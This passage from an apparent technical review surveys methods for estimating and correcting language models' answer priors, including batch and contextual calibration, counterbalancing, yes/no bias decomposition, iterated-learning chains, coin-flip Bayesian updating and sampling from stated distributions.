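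The 0.95 reflects the words in the input as well as an output prior, because words from a collection of tweets that includes many hateful ones carry some evidence of hate, even in random order. Domain-context calibration removes the average of that evidence along with the prior. This is appropriate for the hate-speech set, where the two labels are almost equally common, but it would be a mistake if most of the tweets really were hateful.

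### Averaging over real cases

Zhou and colleagues dropped artificial inputs altogether. Their batch calibration takes M real cases without labels, averages the log-probability of each answer over them, and subtracts the average:

s̄(a) = (1/M) Σ_i log P(a | x_i)

answer = the label with the largest log P(a | x) − s̄(a)

With two labels, the rule is to choose the first only when its log-odds exceed the batch average. About ten cases were enough for good results. The table shows accuracy for the small and large versions of Google's PaLM 2, with one demonstration per label. The last column gives results for a task where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question.

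| Source of the correction | Small model, average of 13 tasks | Large model, average of 13 tasks | Small model, question-and-answer task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 75.2% | 81.2% |
| "N/A" | 62.4% | 77.8% | 56.9% |
| Random words from the task | 65.0% | 76.9% | 65.6% |
| Batch of real cases | 74.4% | 81.1% | 82.5% |

On average, the small model was less accurate with either artificial input than with no adjustment. The batch method did best overall, but it lowered the large model's accuracy by 1.6 to 3.0 points on three of the 13 tasks.

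Its weakness is that an average over real cases reflects the evidence in those cases as well as the model's prior. Suppose a model judges ten emails, nine genuine and one spam, and gets all ten right. Its log-odds for "genuine" are 3 for eight of the genuine emails, 1 for the ninth and −3 for the spam. Subtracting the batch average of 2.2 lowers the ninth email to −1.2, so the method labels it spam, although the model had given it a 73% chance of being genuine. The average was high because most of the emails were genuine, not because the model was biased. Zhang's correction for the image questions in A-OKVQA lowered accuracy for a similar reason.

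*RBCorr* avoids this problem by computing the averages on a small set of questions with known answers, chosen so that every answer is correct equally often. About 100 questions gave stable results. If the evidence is about equally strong for every answer, it cancels out in the average and leaves the prior. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the correction raised the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B from 59.0% to 87.9%. Batch calibration reached 85.5% and contextual calibration 70.8%. On four groups of multiple-choice exam questions, neither RBCorr nor batch calibration changed that model's accuracy by a full point, but contextual calibration lowered it by 9.5 to 14.0 points.

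*RBCorr* also tested whether a correction measured in one setting works in another, using 12 open models from the Falcon3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. A transfer counted as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy. Corrections transferred to another dataset in 22% of attempts, and to another model of the same family or another prompt format in only 10%. A measured preference for "yes" or "A" is therefore specific to the model, the prompt and the kind of question.

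### How much of a preference an empty question reveals

Even when the model, prompt and demonstrations stay the same, an empty question may reveal only part of the preference that affects real cases. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) measured how large that part is when a model gives nearly every input the same label. They tested five models with eight or nine billion parameters: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B-Base and three LLaDA models, which fill in blanks over several passes instead of writing from left to right.

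The choice of label words mattered a great deal. With "circle" and "square" as labels, the models chose "circle" more than 80% of the time in 170 of 172 conditions. With "strong" and "weak", all five models used both labels and usually chose correctly. A model that always gives the same label scores about 50% on a balanced test, as random guessing would, so accuracy does not reveal the problem. Guo and Yuan looked instead at the log-odds of the two labels for each case, which they call the separation:

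sep(x) = log P(first label | x) − log P(second label | x)

Every correction described so far amounts to choosing the first label only if sep(x) exceeds a reference value c. For contextual calibration, c is the separation for an empty input, and for batch calibration it is the batch average. Guo and Yuan compared the methods on 45 collapsed conditions with eight demonstrations each. Contextual calibration and calibration with random words from the task each restored a reasonable balance between the labels in 16 conditions. Batch calibration restored balance in all 45 and good accuracy in 36. In the other nine, the log-odds contained no useful information about the case after the average was subtracted. The test sets were balanced, so the batch method's weakness did not affect these results.

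To explain why contextual calibration failed so often, Guo and Yuan defined the prior share, the separation for an empty input as a fraction of the average separation for real cases:

prior share = |sep(empty)| / |average sep(x)|

Suppose the separations for real cases range from 3 to 5, with an average of 4. If the empty input has a separation of 3.6, the prior share is 0.9. Subtracting 3.6 leaves values from −0.6 to 1.4, so both labels appear again. If the empty input has a separation of 2, the prior share is 0.5. Subtracting 2 leaves values from 1 to 3, so the model still gives the first label every time.

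In the 38 most severe conditions, contextual calibration restored balance in none of the 18 where the prior share was below 0.55 and in four of the five where it was 0.8 or more. Results in between were mixed. Guo and Yuan found these boundaries in the same 38 conditions, so they may not hold for other or larger models.

The empty question always showed the right direction in these conditions, but it often greatly understated the size of the effect. Where calibration failed, the median prior share was 0.46, so more than half of the preference appeared only when the prompt contained a real sentence. Probes without demonstrations were less reliable even about direction. With no demonstrations, the model iLLaDA favoured "safe" over "unsafe", at 61%, but with four or more it answered "unsafe" every time in all 51 conditions. The preference measured without demonstrations predicted the favoured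 label in 33 of the 45 collapsed combinations of model and label pair.

### Reordering the options

The other approach, called counterbalancing, keeps the real case and asks about it several times, changing which letter goes with each answer. Suppose a model picks an answer 80% of the time when its letter is A and 50% of the time when its letter is B. The average, 65%, estimates the model's support for the answer itself, and the difference shows the effect of the letter. This method needs no empty input and no assumption about how common each answer is. But if A is also always the first option, the difference combines a preference for the letter with a preference for the position, and separating the two requires varying letter and position independently.

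PriDe, a method by Zheng and colleagues, estimates a model's prior over the answer letters in multiple-choice questions. It reorders the options so that each one appears under every letter, then averages each letter's log-probability over the arrangements. Every option contributes equally to every letter's average, so differences between the averages reflect the letters. To save computation, the method does this for a small sample of questions, then divides the answer probabilities for the rest by the resulting prior.

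Such a correction does not remove every effect of order. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, studied labels that form a scale, such as film review ratings from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). They reversed the scale, so that 1 meant very positive, and relabelled the 25 demonstrations to match. A model that followed the definitions would change the number it gave a review so that the rating kept the same meaning.

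Ten models from seven providers judged 200 reviews in both orders. Reversing the order changed a model's opinion on between 8.5% of reviews (GPT-5.4) and 19.5% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick). Other rearrangements often had larger effects. Moving some or all of the demonstrations after the review changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's opinion at least once for 61.5% of reviews, and moving all of them after the review lowered its accuracy by 26 points.

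Those results come from greedy decoding, which Wang and colleagues treat as perfectly repeatable, although online services do not always return the same answer twice. They also ran the models at a temperature of 0.7 and measured how often repeating a prompt changed the opinion. In six of the ten models, reversing the scale changed significantly more opinions than repeating the prompt did. In the other four (both DeepSeek V4 models, Qwen3.7-Plus and Grok 4.3), it did not, so some of their changes may be noise.

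On Qwen3-8B, neither method of prior correction made opinions more stable when the scale was reversed. The share of opinions that changed rose by 0.7 points with PriDe and by 3.3 points with contextual calibration. Both methods subtract a fixed amount for each number, so they can correct a general bias toward 4 but not mistakes that depend on the review, such as treating a 5 as praise after the prompt has defined it as very negative.

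### Yes-or-no answers compared with ratings

The answer format can matter as much as the order of the options. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B) to answer as survey respondents with given backgrounds. The models judged 210 statements about values, either on a scale from 0 (completely oppose) to 10 (completely support) or by choosing between two answers.

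The models supported 74.5% of statements on the scale, where ratings above 5 counted as support, but only 60.7% when they had to answer yes or no. They supported 65.7% when 1 meant support and 0 meant opposition, and 58.7% when the digits were swapped. Because support stayed low after the swap, a preference for a particular digit cannot explain the difference between the scale and binary formats. People may show the opposite pattern, since Lu and colleagues cite a survey of Honduran households in which respondents were 13% more likely to answer "yes" in a binary format than on a scale.

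These figures do not show which format causes the gap. A model that overuses 7 and 8 on rating scales would produce the same gap even if its yes-or-no answers were unbiased. Lu and colleagues therefore added a task with human ratings for comparison, judging whether 213 news headlines were positive or negative. The models' scale ratings were not consistently more positive or negative than the human ratings, but their binary answers leaned negative. This suggests that the binary format caused the gap, at least for headlines.

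The headline task also showed a preference for the word "no". The models rated 39.9% of headlines as positive on the scale, 23.2% when asked whether the headline was positive, and 59.3% when asked whether it was negative, where "no" meant positive. *RBCorr* also found a moderate preference for "no" in its 12 open models, on questions with correct answers.

Averaging the two questions gives 41%, close to the result on the scale. But when the models answered with K or L, each meaning positive half the time, they called only 24.6% of headlines positive. So two reasonable ways of cancelling a preference for "no" disagree by about 17 points. One possible reason is that changing the question from "positive" to "negative" does more than reverse the meaning of "yes".

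### Separating a position, a word and a verdict

A yes-or-no answer combines a position on the page, a word, and a verdict that accepts or rejects what the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, designed an experiment to separate them. It tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on twenty moral dilemmas. Varying the reasoning settings gave 23 configurations, which answered 1.35 million prompts in total. Each dilemma is a choice between following a moral rule and breaking it for a greater overall benefit. The main results cover 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the other two.

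Huang first estimated each model's opinion without asking any yes-or-no questions. The models rated how acceptable each course of action was, on scales of 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with several wordings and with the scales running in both directions. The model's stance, θ, is the average rating of the rule-breaking course minus that of the other, expressed between −1 and 1. A single yes-or-no answer provides no such independent measure of the model's opinion. The rating scales could have biases of their own, but different versions disagreed by only 0.10 to 0.21, whereas some effects in the yes-or-no questions reached 0.9.

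The yes-or-no questions came in pairs that differed in one word: "Do you APPROVE" or "Do you OPPOSE" the rule-breaking course. Let p₊ be the probability that the model chooses that course when "yes" is the way to choose it, and p₋ the probability when "no" is. Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 estimates the stance, and

b = p₊ − p₋ measures the pull towards "yes".

If p₊ is 0.9 and p₋ is 0.5, both z and b are 0.4. The model favours the course, and it also favours saying "yes".

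When the prompt lists "yes" first, b includes any preference for the first option. Huang therefore repeated every pair with "no" first. The average of the two values of b is the effect of the word, and half their difference is the effect of position. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off, b was −0.91 with "yes" first and −0.49 with "no" first. This gives a word effect of −0.70 and a position effect of −0.21, so the model strongly favoured "no" and more weakly favoured the second option. Only 43% of this model's complete sets of answers were usable, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern, with effects of −0.40 and −0.33, while both Gemini models favoured the first option.

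These swaps cannot separate the word "yes" from the act of agreeing with the question, because the two always go together. A pull towards agreeing could cancel a pull towards the word "no", leaving a measured word effect close to zero. Huang therefore replaced the words with letters, for example A for yes and B for no, and independently varied the verb, which letter meant yes, and the order of the letters, giving eight versions of each question. Huang calls the remaining preference for agreeing "verdict attachment".

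With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna had a word effect of only −0.03, but a verdict attachment of 0.42. For an evenly balanced dilemma, that is like choosing the rule-breaking course 71% of the time when agreeing selects it, and 29% when disagreeing does. Luna's verdict attachment was between 0.16 and 0.42 with five pairs of labels at all three reasoning settings, so the result was not specific to A and B. Claude Sonnet 5 showed a similar pattern, at 0.26 and 0.32 in its two settings. Verdict attachment was close to zero in the two Claude 4.5 models, which had the largest word effects.

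The size of the effect depends heavily on the wording. Huang also tested two complete questions, one for each course of action, instead of changing the verb. Luna's verdict attachment fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, which is not clearly different from zero. The earlier figure of 0.42 may therefore reflect how the model handles "approve" and "oppose" together with a letter code, more than a general tendency to agree. Lu and colleagues found the opposite tendency, to reject statements, in older models and with different questions.

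### Strong opinions can hide a bias

A preference among labels has little effect when the model has a strong opinion about the case. Huang describes this with a formula:

P = σ((θ ± m)/s)

Here P is the probability of choosing the rule-breaking course, and σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. The offset m is the strength of the label preference, added when the preference favours that course and subtracted when it opposes it. The width s measures how gradually the model moves from one answer to the other as its stance changes. The log-odds are the sum of θ/s, which depends on the dilemma, and ±m/s, which does not. This sum has the same form as Bayes' rule in log-odds, which adds the evidence to the prior.

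If the label preference m is 0.2 and s is 0.2, the two versions of a question give 73% and 27% when the stance is 0, a difference of 46 points. When the stance is 0.8, they give 99% and 95%, a difference of 4 points. For a less decisive model, with the same m but s = 1, the difference at a stance of 0 is 10 points. The same label preference can therefore look large or small depending on the questions and on how decisive the model is.

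A small measured effect can mean that a model has little preference or that it had too few close calls to reveal one. GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning off had almost no word effect, and 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it, so a real preference would have shown up. Gemini 3 Flash also looked almost unbiased, but only three dilemmas were close calls for it. The fitted formula gave it a sizeable lean towards "no" and a smaller one towards the first option, both hidden because its answers to the other dilemmas were firm. For Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning, s was 0.03, and so few answers were in doubt that Huang could not tell whether it had a preference. The fits use at most 18 dilemmas and assume that a preference shifts the log-odds equally in both directions.

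Reasoning reduced the largest effects. Compared with reasoning off, the overall yes-or-no bias moved towards zero by 0.70 in Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 in Claude Opus 5. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning cut the position effect from −0.13 to −0.02 but did not clearly change the word effect. In GPT-5.6 Luna, the overall bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at every setting, while verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and then 0.22. In GPT-5.4 mini, the bias rose from 0.01 to 0.19 at low effort, then fell to 0.11 at high effort.

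The reasoning setting also does not reliably indicate how much a model reasons. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of prompts, and Claude Sonnet 5 produced none on 99.1%. Comparing "off" with "low" in these models therefore mostly means comparing two runs without reasoning.

Huang also removed the labels. The models wrote in their own words what they would do, and two other models sorted the replies by the course of action chosen. Both sorting models classified 97.5% of about 23,000 replies as containing a clear decision, and they never assigned the same reply to opposite courses. The resulting stances had a median correlation of 0.87 with those from the rating scales, and agreed equally well with z, the estimate from the counterbalanced yes-or-no questions.

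## Inferring a prior from a model's predictions

Researchers can infer a model's prior by giving the model some information about a quantity, recording its prediction, and using Bayes' rule to work out which prior would have produced that prediction. This differs from random-number requests and empty inputs, which reveal a prior because they contain no evidence.

### A chain of predictions

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used each of GPT-4's answers to generate the next question. To study male lifespans, they gave GPT-4 the current age of a random man and asked what age he might reach. If the man is 40 and GPT-4 answers 78, a program picks a new age between 1 and 78, with all ages equally likely, and asks GPT-4 about a man of that age. After enough rounds, the predictions should follow GPT-4's prior over lifespans,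 whatever the first age was.

Psychologists had already used such chains with people. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved the underlying theorem in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, which concerns people who each learn a language from the previous learner. The theorem assumes that all learners have the same prior and that each one draws an answer at random from the posterior, the distribution that Bayes' rule gives when the prior is updated on the evidence. It also assumes that the evidence is generated from the same likelihood that the learners assume.

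To see why the chain settles on the prior, let h be a lifespan, d an age, p(h) the prior, and p(d | h) the probability of meeting a man at age d if he will live to h. Suppose the current prediction already follows p(h). The program draws an age from p(d | h), so over many chains the ages follow p(d). The model then draws a new lifespan h′ from its posterior, p(h′ | d). The probability of each new lifespan is

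Σ_d p(d) p(h′ | d) = Σ_d p(h′) p(d | h′) = p(h′)

The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of all ages sum to one. The new prediction therefore follows the prior too, so the prior is a stationary distribution of the chain. If the chain can reach any value from any other, it approaches this distribution from every starting point.

For example, suppose an insect lives for one or two summers, and a model's prior gives these lifespans probabilities of 25% and 75%. The model predicts the lifespan from the summer the insect is now in. An insect that lives two summers is equally likely to be in either, so by Bayes' rule an insect in its first summer has a 40% chance of living only one. After predicting one summer, the chain predicts one again 40% of the time. After predicting two, it predicts one 20% of the time, because the next insect is in its first summer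 only half the time. These rates balance when one summer makes up 25% of predictions, which is the prior. A chain that starts from one summer approaches this share quickly, reaching 40%, 28% and 26% after one, two and three rounds.

If the model always gave the most probable lifespan instead of sampling, it would answer "two" every time, and the chain would give an estimated prior of 100% for two summers. A wrong likelihood also distorts the result. If the program placed two-summer insects in their first summer 80% of the time, but the model assumed 50%, the chain would settle at 35% for one summer.

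For a man met by chance, it is reasonable to draw his current age uniformly from his lifespan. Zhu and Griffiths used the same rule for a film's box-office takings, where it fits less well. Films usually earn most of their money early in their run, so at a random moment a film has probably taken more than half of its final total.

### Priors over everyday quantities

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each quantity, using GPT-4 at a temperature of 1. The table shows the six everyday quantities, the largest starting value they used for each, and their estimate of how many rounds the predictions took to settle.

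| Quantity | Starting maximum | Rounds to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Male lifespan | 150 years | 2 |
| Cake baking time | 120 minutes | 3 |
| Film running time | 800 minutes | 5 |
| Pharaoh's reign | 100 years | 8 |
| Length of a poem | 200 lines | 10 |
| Film takings | $3,000 million | 11 |

The most common values matched those from earlier chains with people, though Zhu and Griffiths could only compare the published graphs by eye. The largest difference was for pharaohs' reigns, which people overestimate, apparently because they have modern lifespans in mind. GPT-4's predictions were more realistic. The estimates for poems and film takings are less reliable because those chains settled only one or two rounds before the end.

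A prior over lifespans mostly reflects knowledge about the world, but the chain cannot separate this knowledge from a bias toward particular numbers. If GPT-4 tended to answer 78 when 77 and 79 were just as plausible, the histogram would peak at 78, as it would if GPT-4 had learned that 78 was the more likely lifespan.

Only one group of chains was tested against separate answers. GPT-4 was told how many of 16 DNA fragments with a protein, and how many of 16 without it, had a gene switched on, and had to estimate how strongly the protein switches the gene on or off. The background strength is w₀ and the protein's strength is w₁, both between 0 and 1. If the protein promotes switching on (the generative case), the gene is on in a fragment with the protein with probability 1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁). If the protein blocks it (the preventive case), the probability is w₀(1 − w₁). With w₀ = 0.3 and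 w₁ = 0.5, these probabilities are 0.65 and 0.15. The chains produced a joint prior over the two strengths.

Zhu and Griffiths then asked GPT-4 for new judgements based on groups of 8, 16 or 32 fragments, and compared its answers with Bayesian calculations that used different priors. In the generative case, the typical error was 0.19 with the recovered prior, 0.21 with a uniform prior and 0.25 with a prior favouring a few strong causes, which psychologists had proposed for people. In the preventive case, the uniform prior did slightly better than the recovered one, with an error of 0.26 compared with 0.27, and the psychologists' prior had an error of 0.29. Calculations using the recovered prior had the highest correlation with GPT-4's answers in both cases.

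This is weak support for the method. The differences from the uniform prior are only 0.02 and 0.01, and Zhu and Griffiths give no margin of error for them. The errors are about a fifth to a quarter of the scale. Some of that error is unavoidable if GPT-4 samples from the posterior, because the calculations predict the posterior's average, and individual samples scatter around it.

Zhu and Griffiths also applied the method to events that GPT-4 was reluctant to predict directly. They asked GPT-4 when AI would surpass people in all areas if it reached human level by a given year, then drew the year for the next question uniformly between 2024 and the answer. The median answer was 2042. Similar chains gave 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a Mars colony.

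These dates depend heavily on how the chain works. Suppose a model always adds nine years to the date in the question. After an answer of 2042, the date in the next question is 2033 on average, so the next answer is again 2042 on average. The answers would therefore average 2042 even if the model had no prior over when superhuman AI will arrive.

### When the answers are not random draws

The theorem applies only to a model that samples from its posterior, but Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o fails to sample even from distributions stated in the prompt. If a model chooses its answers by some other rule, what researchers can infer from a chain depends on that rule.

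Zhu and Griffiths told GPT-4 how many of ten coin flips had come up heads and asked how many heads to expect in another 100. If it answered 70, they simulated ten flips of a coin that lands on heads 70% of the time and reported the result in the next question. By the last round, most estimates of the coin's bias were close to 0 or 1. Zhu and Griffiths interpreted this U-shaped distribution as GPT-4's prior, and it resembles the results of similar experiments with people.

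Cui and Yu (2025) offer another explanation in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*. If a model has no prior and always repeats the observed proportion, it predicts 70 heads in 100 after seeing seven in ten. The simulated flips then move the proportion up or down at random until a sample has all heads or all tails. The chain can't change after that, so the simulated flips alone produce a U shape.

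Cui and Yu point out that, for this rule, the probability of ending at all heads equals the starting proportion. A chain that starts with three heads in ten ends at all heads 30% of the time, and one that starts with seven ends there 70% of the time. Under the theorem, the starting point would make no difference. They therefore ran the coin chains from different starting points with six models:

- GPT-4o-mini's results depended on the start and closely matched the proportion rule.
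- Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the same distribution from every start, but it was centred on a fair coin instead of being U-shaped.
- Llama 3.1 70B also reached one distribution, skewed towards tails.
- GPT-4o always ended near all heads. It avoided predicting zero heads, so a chain could escape from all tails but not from all heads. Gemma 2 2B did the opposite.

Cui and Yu did not test GPT-4, so its U shape could be a prior or the result of repeating proportions. Zhu and Griffiths started their chains from coins with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads. Comparing the three groups would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but they show only one combined histogram. They also list the coin chains as settling after one round, yet describe a gradual shift towards the extremes. The statistical test they used for the causal chains mainly detects a move to higher or lower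 values, so if they used it here too, it could have missed a distribution that was spreading evenly in both directions.

The theorem applies only if every start leads to the same result, but this convergence does not show that a model samples. The rule that adds nine years would also converge, as would a model that always predicts two summers for the insect. In Cui and Yu's lifespan experiment, all six models converged from every starting age. This rules out repeating the man's current age, but not a fixed rule that turns each age into one sensible prediction.

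Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026) show mathematically in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* that a chain can converge to a single distribution even when a model's answers to different questions contradict one another and fit no joint distribution. It is enough that every possible answer has some probability at each step. Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for uniform random numbers from 0 to 99 in groups of 16, repeatedly redrawing some numbers while showing the model the others. With the base model, this gave a more even spread than separate requests, but with the instruction-tuned model, the bias in its separate answers carried over into the chain.

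Chains can still recover real information from models that are not strictly Bayesian. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) used BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, to rewrite sentences one word at a time. The frequency ranking of words in the resulting sentences correlated at 0.75 with the ranking in BERT's training text. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues more generally that Bayesian models can be useful for studying systems that only roughly follow Bayes' rule. For GPT-4, however, there is no comparable outside check on most of the recovered priors.

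### Subtracting the evidence directly

The method of Cheng and colleagues needs no chain and no sampling, because it works with the probabilities a model gives to every answer. For each of m prompts, they take the log-ratio y between an answer's probability and that of a reference answer. They assume that

yᵢ = u + δᵢ + noise

Here u is the prior log-ratio, the same for all prompts, and δᵢ is the evidence in prompt i, which the researcher must supply. The noise has variance σ². Cheng and colleagues also assume in advance that u is probably near zero, with a precision of τ (the inverse of a variance). The best estimate of u minimises

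Σ(yᵢ − u − δᵢ)² / (2σ²) + τu²/2

Setting the derivative to zero gives Σ(yᵢ − u − δᵢ) = τσ²u, and solving for u gives

u = Σ(yᵢ − δᵢ) / (m + τσ²)

The estimate is the average log-ratio after subtracting the evidence, shrunk slightly towards zero. With 200 prompts, τ = 1 and a noise variance of 4, it shrinks by only 2%. Cheng and colleagues find the minimum by iterative numerical optimisation, but it can be calculated exactly in this way. If all the offsets are zero, the estimate is almost the same as the average that batch calibration subtracts.

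The result therefore depends on the assumed offsets. Suppose three prompts give log-ratios of 1, 2 and 3 in favour of answer A over answer B, and τσ² is 1. If the prompts contain no evidence, u is 6/4, or 1.5, a prior probability of 82% for A. If each prompt contains evidence of 1 for A, u is 3/4, a prior probability of 68%. The log-ratios are the same in both cases, so neither they nor the narrow intervals that Cheng and colleagues report can show which offsets are right.

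They first tested the method on artificial data with a known prior over the 26 possible shifts of an alphabet cipher. Every prompt contained evidence favouring a shift of 12 or 18. The estimate matched the known prior, while a plain average wrongly favoured those two shifts. Because the researchers chose the offsets when they created the data, this confirms that the calculation works when the offsets are correct.

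Cheng and colleagues tested the language models Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B on the random-letter ciphers, with 200 strings per model and all offsets set to zero. The Gemma models concentrated their probability on a few shifts, most of them small, and the 4B version strongly favoured one of them. Cheng and colleagues suggest this may reflect the traditional Caesar cipher, which uses a shift of 3. Llama spread its probability more widely and gave more of it to large shifts.

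Part of this difference could come from how the models split numbers into tokens. Cheng and colleagues do not mention a stop factor like Ansari's. Without one, Gemma's score for a shift of 1 would also include answers from 10 to 19, and its score for 2 would also include answers from 20 to 25, because Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time. Llama would not be affected, because it writes each of these numbers as a single token.

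The second test used the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. Cheng and colleagues chose questions whose text does not contain the answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". They classified each answer as matching the stereotype, going against it, or "unknown". They then estimated a separate prior for each of six topics, including age, disability and religion.

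The benchmark's usual score combines how often a model fails to answer "unknown" with how strongly its other answers follow the stereotype. The probabilities of the three possible answers show these separately. For example, a model that gives the stereotyped answer a probability of 0.55, its opposite 0.35 and "unknown" 0.10 favours the stereotype by 0.20. A model with probabilities of 0.20, 0 and 0.80 favours it by the same amount, but usually chooses "unknown", which the first model rarely does. Gemma 3 4B had similar scores for disability and religion, although it seldom chose "unknown" for disability and usually chose it for religion. The 1B model often divided its probability fairly evenly between the two groups, so its bias score was low even though it was guessing without evidence.

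These estimates are less clearly output priors than those from random letters. A passage that does not answer a question can still contain words that the model associates with one group, just as random words from hateful tweets moved GPT-J towards "hate". With zero offsets, the method counts these associations as part of the prior. That may be reasonable for measuring social bias, but the result describes how a model responds to a kind of passage rather than its bias before it is given one.

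### Coin flips

With coin flips, researchers can measure a model's preference before it sees any evidence, then add evidence of known strength. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that models assigned to "heads" and "tails" after 50 phrases such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". The models were small open ones from the Gemma 2, Phi, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMoE families, and all of them leaned towards heads.

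When told that the coin was biased, base models still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, whatever percentage the prompt stated. Instruction-tuned models did better, especially when the coin always or never landed on heads. Model size made little difference in Pythia, a family of base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

Showing the models actual flips worked better. As few as three flips brought the predictions noticeably closer to the coin's true bias, though even 100 did not remove the gap entirely. Gupta and colleagues compared this with Bayesian updating, where a Beta distribution describes uncertainty about the coin's bias. Its two parameters, α and β, act like earlier counts of heads and tails. After k heads in n flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is

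(α + k) / (α + β + n)

With α = 7 and β = 3, the probability of heads starts at 70% and falls to 45% after two heads in ten flips. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.3, it also starts at 70%, but the same flips lower it to 25%.

The standard formula gives equal weight to all flips, but the models gave more weight to recent ones. Gupta and colleagues therefore multiplied the old counts by a factor γ before adding each new flip. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the best-fitting γ was 0.88, so after ten flips the prior has 28% of its original weight. The total weight of past flips levels off at 1/(1 − γ), or about eight flips for this model, which may be why 100 examples were not enough for an accurate estimate. Tuning reduced that total from about eight flips to about two in Llama and from 2.0 to 1.4 in Gemma 2 2B, but raised it from about three to eleven in Mistral 7B.

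Gupta and colleagues conclude that errors come mainly from poor priors, because the models' updates broadly follow Bayes' rule. Later results fit this less well. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed coin flips one at a time to seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. A prior leaning towards heads would not produce both errors, because its influence should fade over 100 flips.

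The preference for heads is compatible with the U-shaped prior that Zhu and Griffiths reported. A prior over a coin's bias covers every possible long-run share of heads, and the probability of heads on the next flip is the average of that distribution. A symmetrical U shape has an average of 50%, so it implies no preference for heads. But a beta distribution with an average of 70% can be U-shaped (α = 0.7, β = 0.3) or have a single peak (α = 7, β = 3). As Samanta and colleagues note, one next-flip probability is not enough to determine the whole distribution. The preference for heads may also come partly from the words themselves, because some models have a single token for "heads" but need two for "tails", which suggests that "tails" is rarer in their training text.

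In principle, one more flip would distinguish the two shapes. After one tail, the probability of heads falls from 70% to 35% for the U shape, but only to 64% for the single peak. This test works only if the model gives the new flip its proper weight.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, found that this weight depends on the question and on how the prompt presents the evidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted probability of heads on the next flip rose by 0.74 points for each point rise in the share of heads among 64 listed flips, but by only 0.01 for each point rise in a stated probability. When the question was about the expected number of heads in the next 100 flips, the answer followed a stated probability but barely moved with the listed flips (0.02). This helps explain why the base models that Gupta and colleagues tested ignored a stated bias. Their tests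 and the chains, in which the prompt summarises the flips and the answer is an expected number, may therefore measure different things.

Li and colleagues also added new flips to see how many it took to outweigh the old evidence. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would count 64 earlier flips as 64. Nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters counted them as between 20 and 53 when the prompt listed them, and as between 9 and 151 when it gave only the totals. In three of these models, reasoning before answering brought both figures to between 58 and 67, because the models wrote down the counts and added them up. Among newer commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both the list and the totals a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the totals only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the list.

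## Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A prompt can state how often each answer should occur, for example A 70% of the time and B 30%. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could repeat such a distribution accurately, but its answers over many separate calls did not match it. They tracked the problem across the stages of training and found that it distorts the results of simulated opinion surveys.

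### One answer in every call

At a temperature of 1, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of 200 calls for a random integer from 1 to 100, and only 15 of the 100 numbers ever came up. It gave 7 in 97% of calls for the range 1 to 10, and heads in 85% of coin flips. Its random decimals between 0 and 1 all fell between 0.27 and 0.76. When the prompt ruled out 42, GPT-4o never gave it, but gave 37 in 52% of calls.

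Stating a distribution in the prompt did not make GPT-4o sample from it. With a target of 70% A and 30% B, it gave A in all 200 calls, and with the percentages reversed, it gave B in all 200. Another prompt asked for 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o avoided the excluded numbers but gave 1 every time.

Some models do not reliably choose the likelier option. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, found that GPT-4o-mini often picks the first of two options regardless of the odds implied by the prompt, while Llama 3.1 8B often picks the second.

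Newer models have the same problem to different degrees. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls that asked for a number from 1 to 100. GPT-5.4 was the most varied, giving 59 different numbers, and its most common answer, 73, appeared in only 11% of calls. Jang and colleagues also gave five stated target distributions to five models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and target, the total variation distance between the answers and the target was more than 0.20.

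### Why temperature cannot repair it

The logits show the same concentration before any token is drawn. For the 70/30 target, GPT-4o's top two answers were 14.75 nats apart. When the prompt omitted the percentages, the gap was 6.50 nats, so stating the distribution made the model's choice more lopsided.

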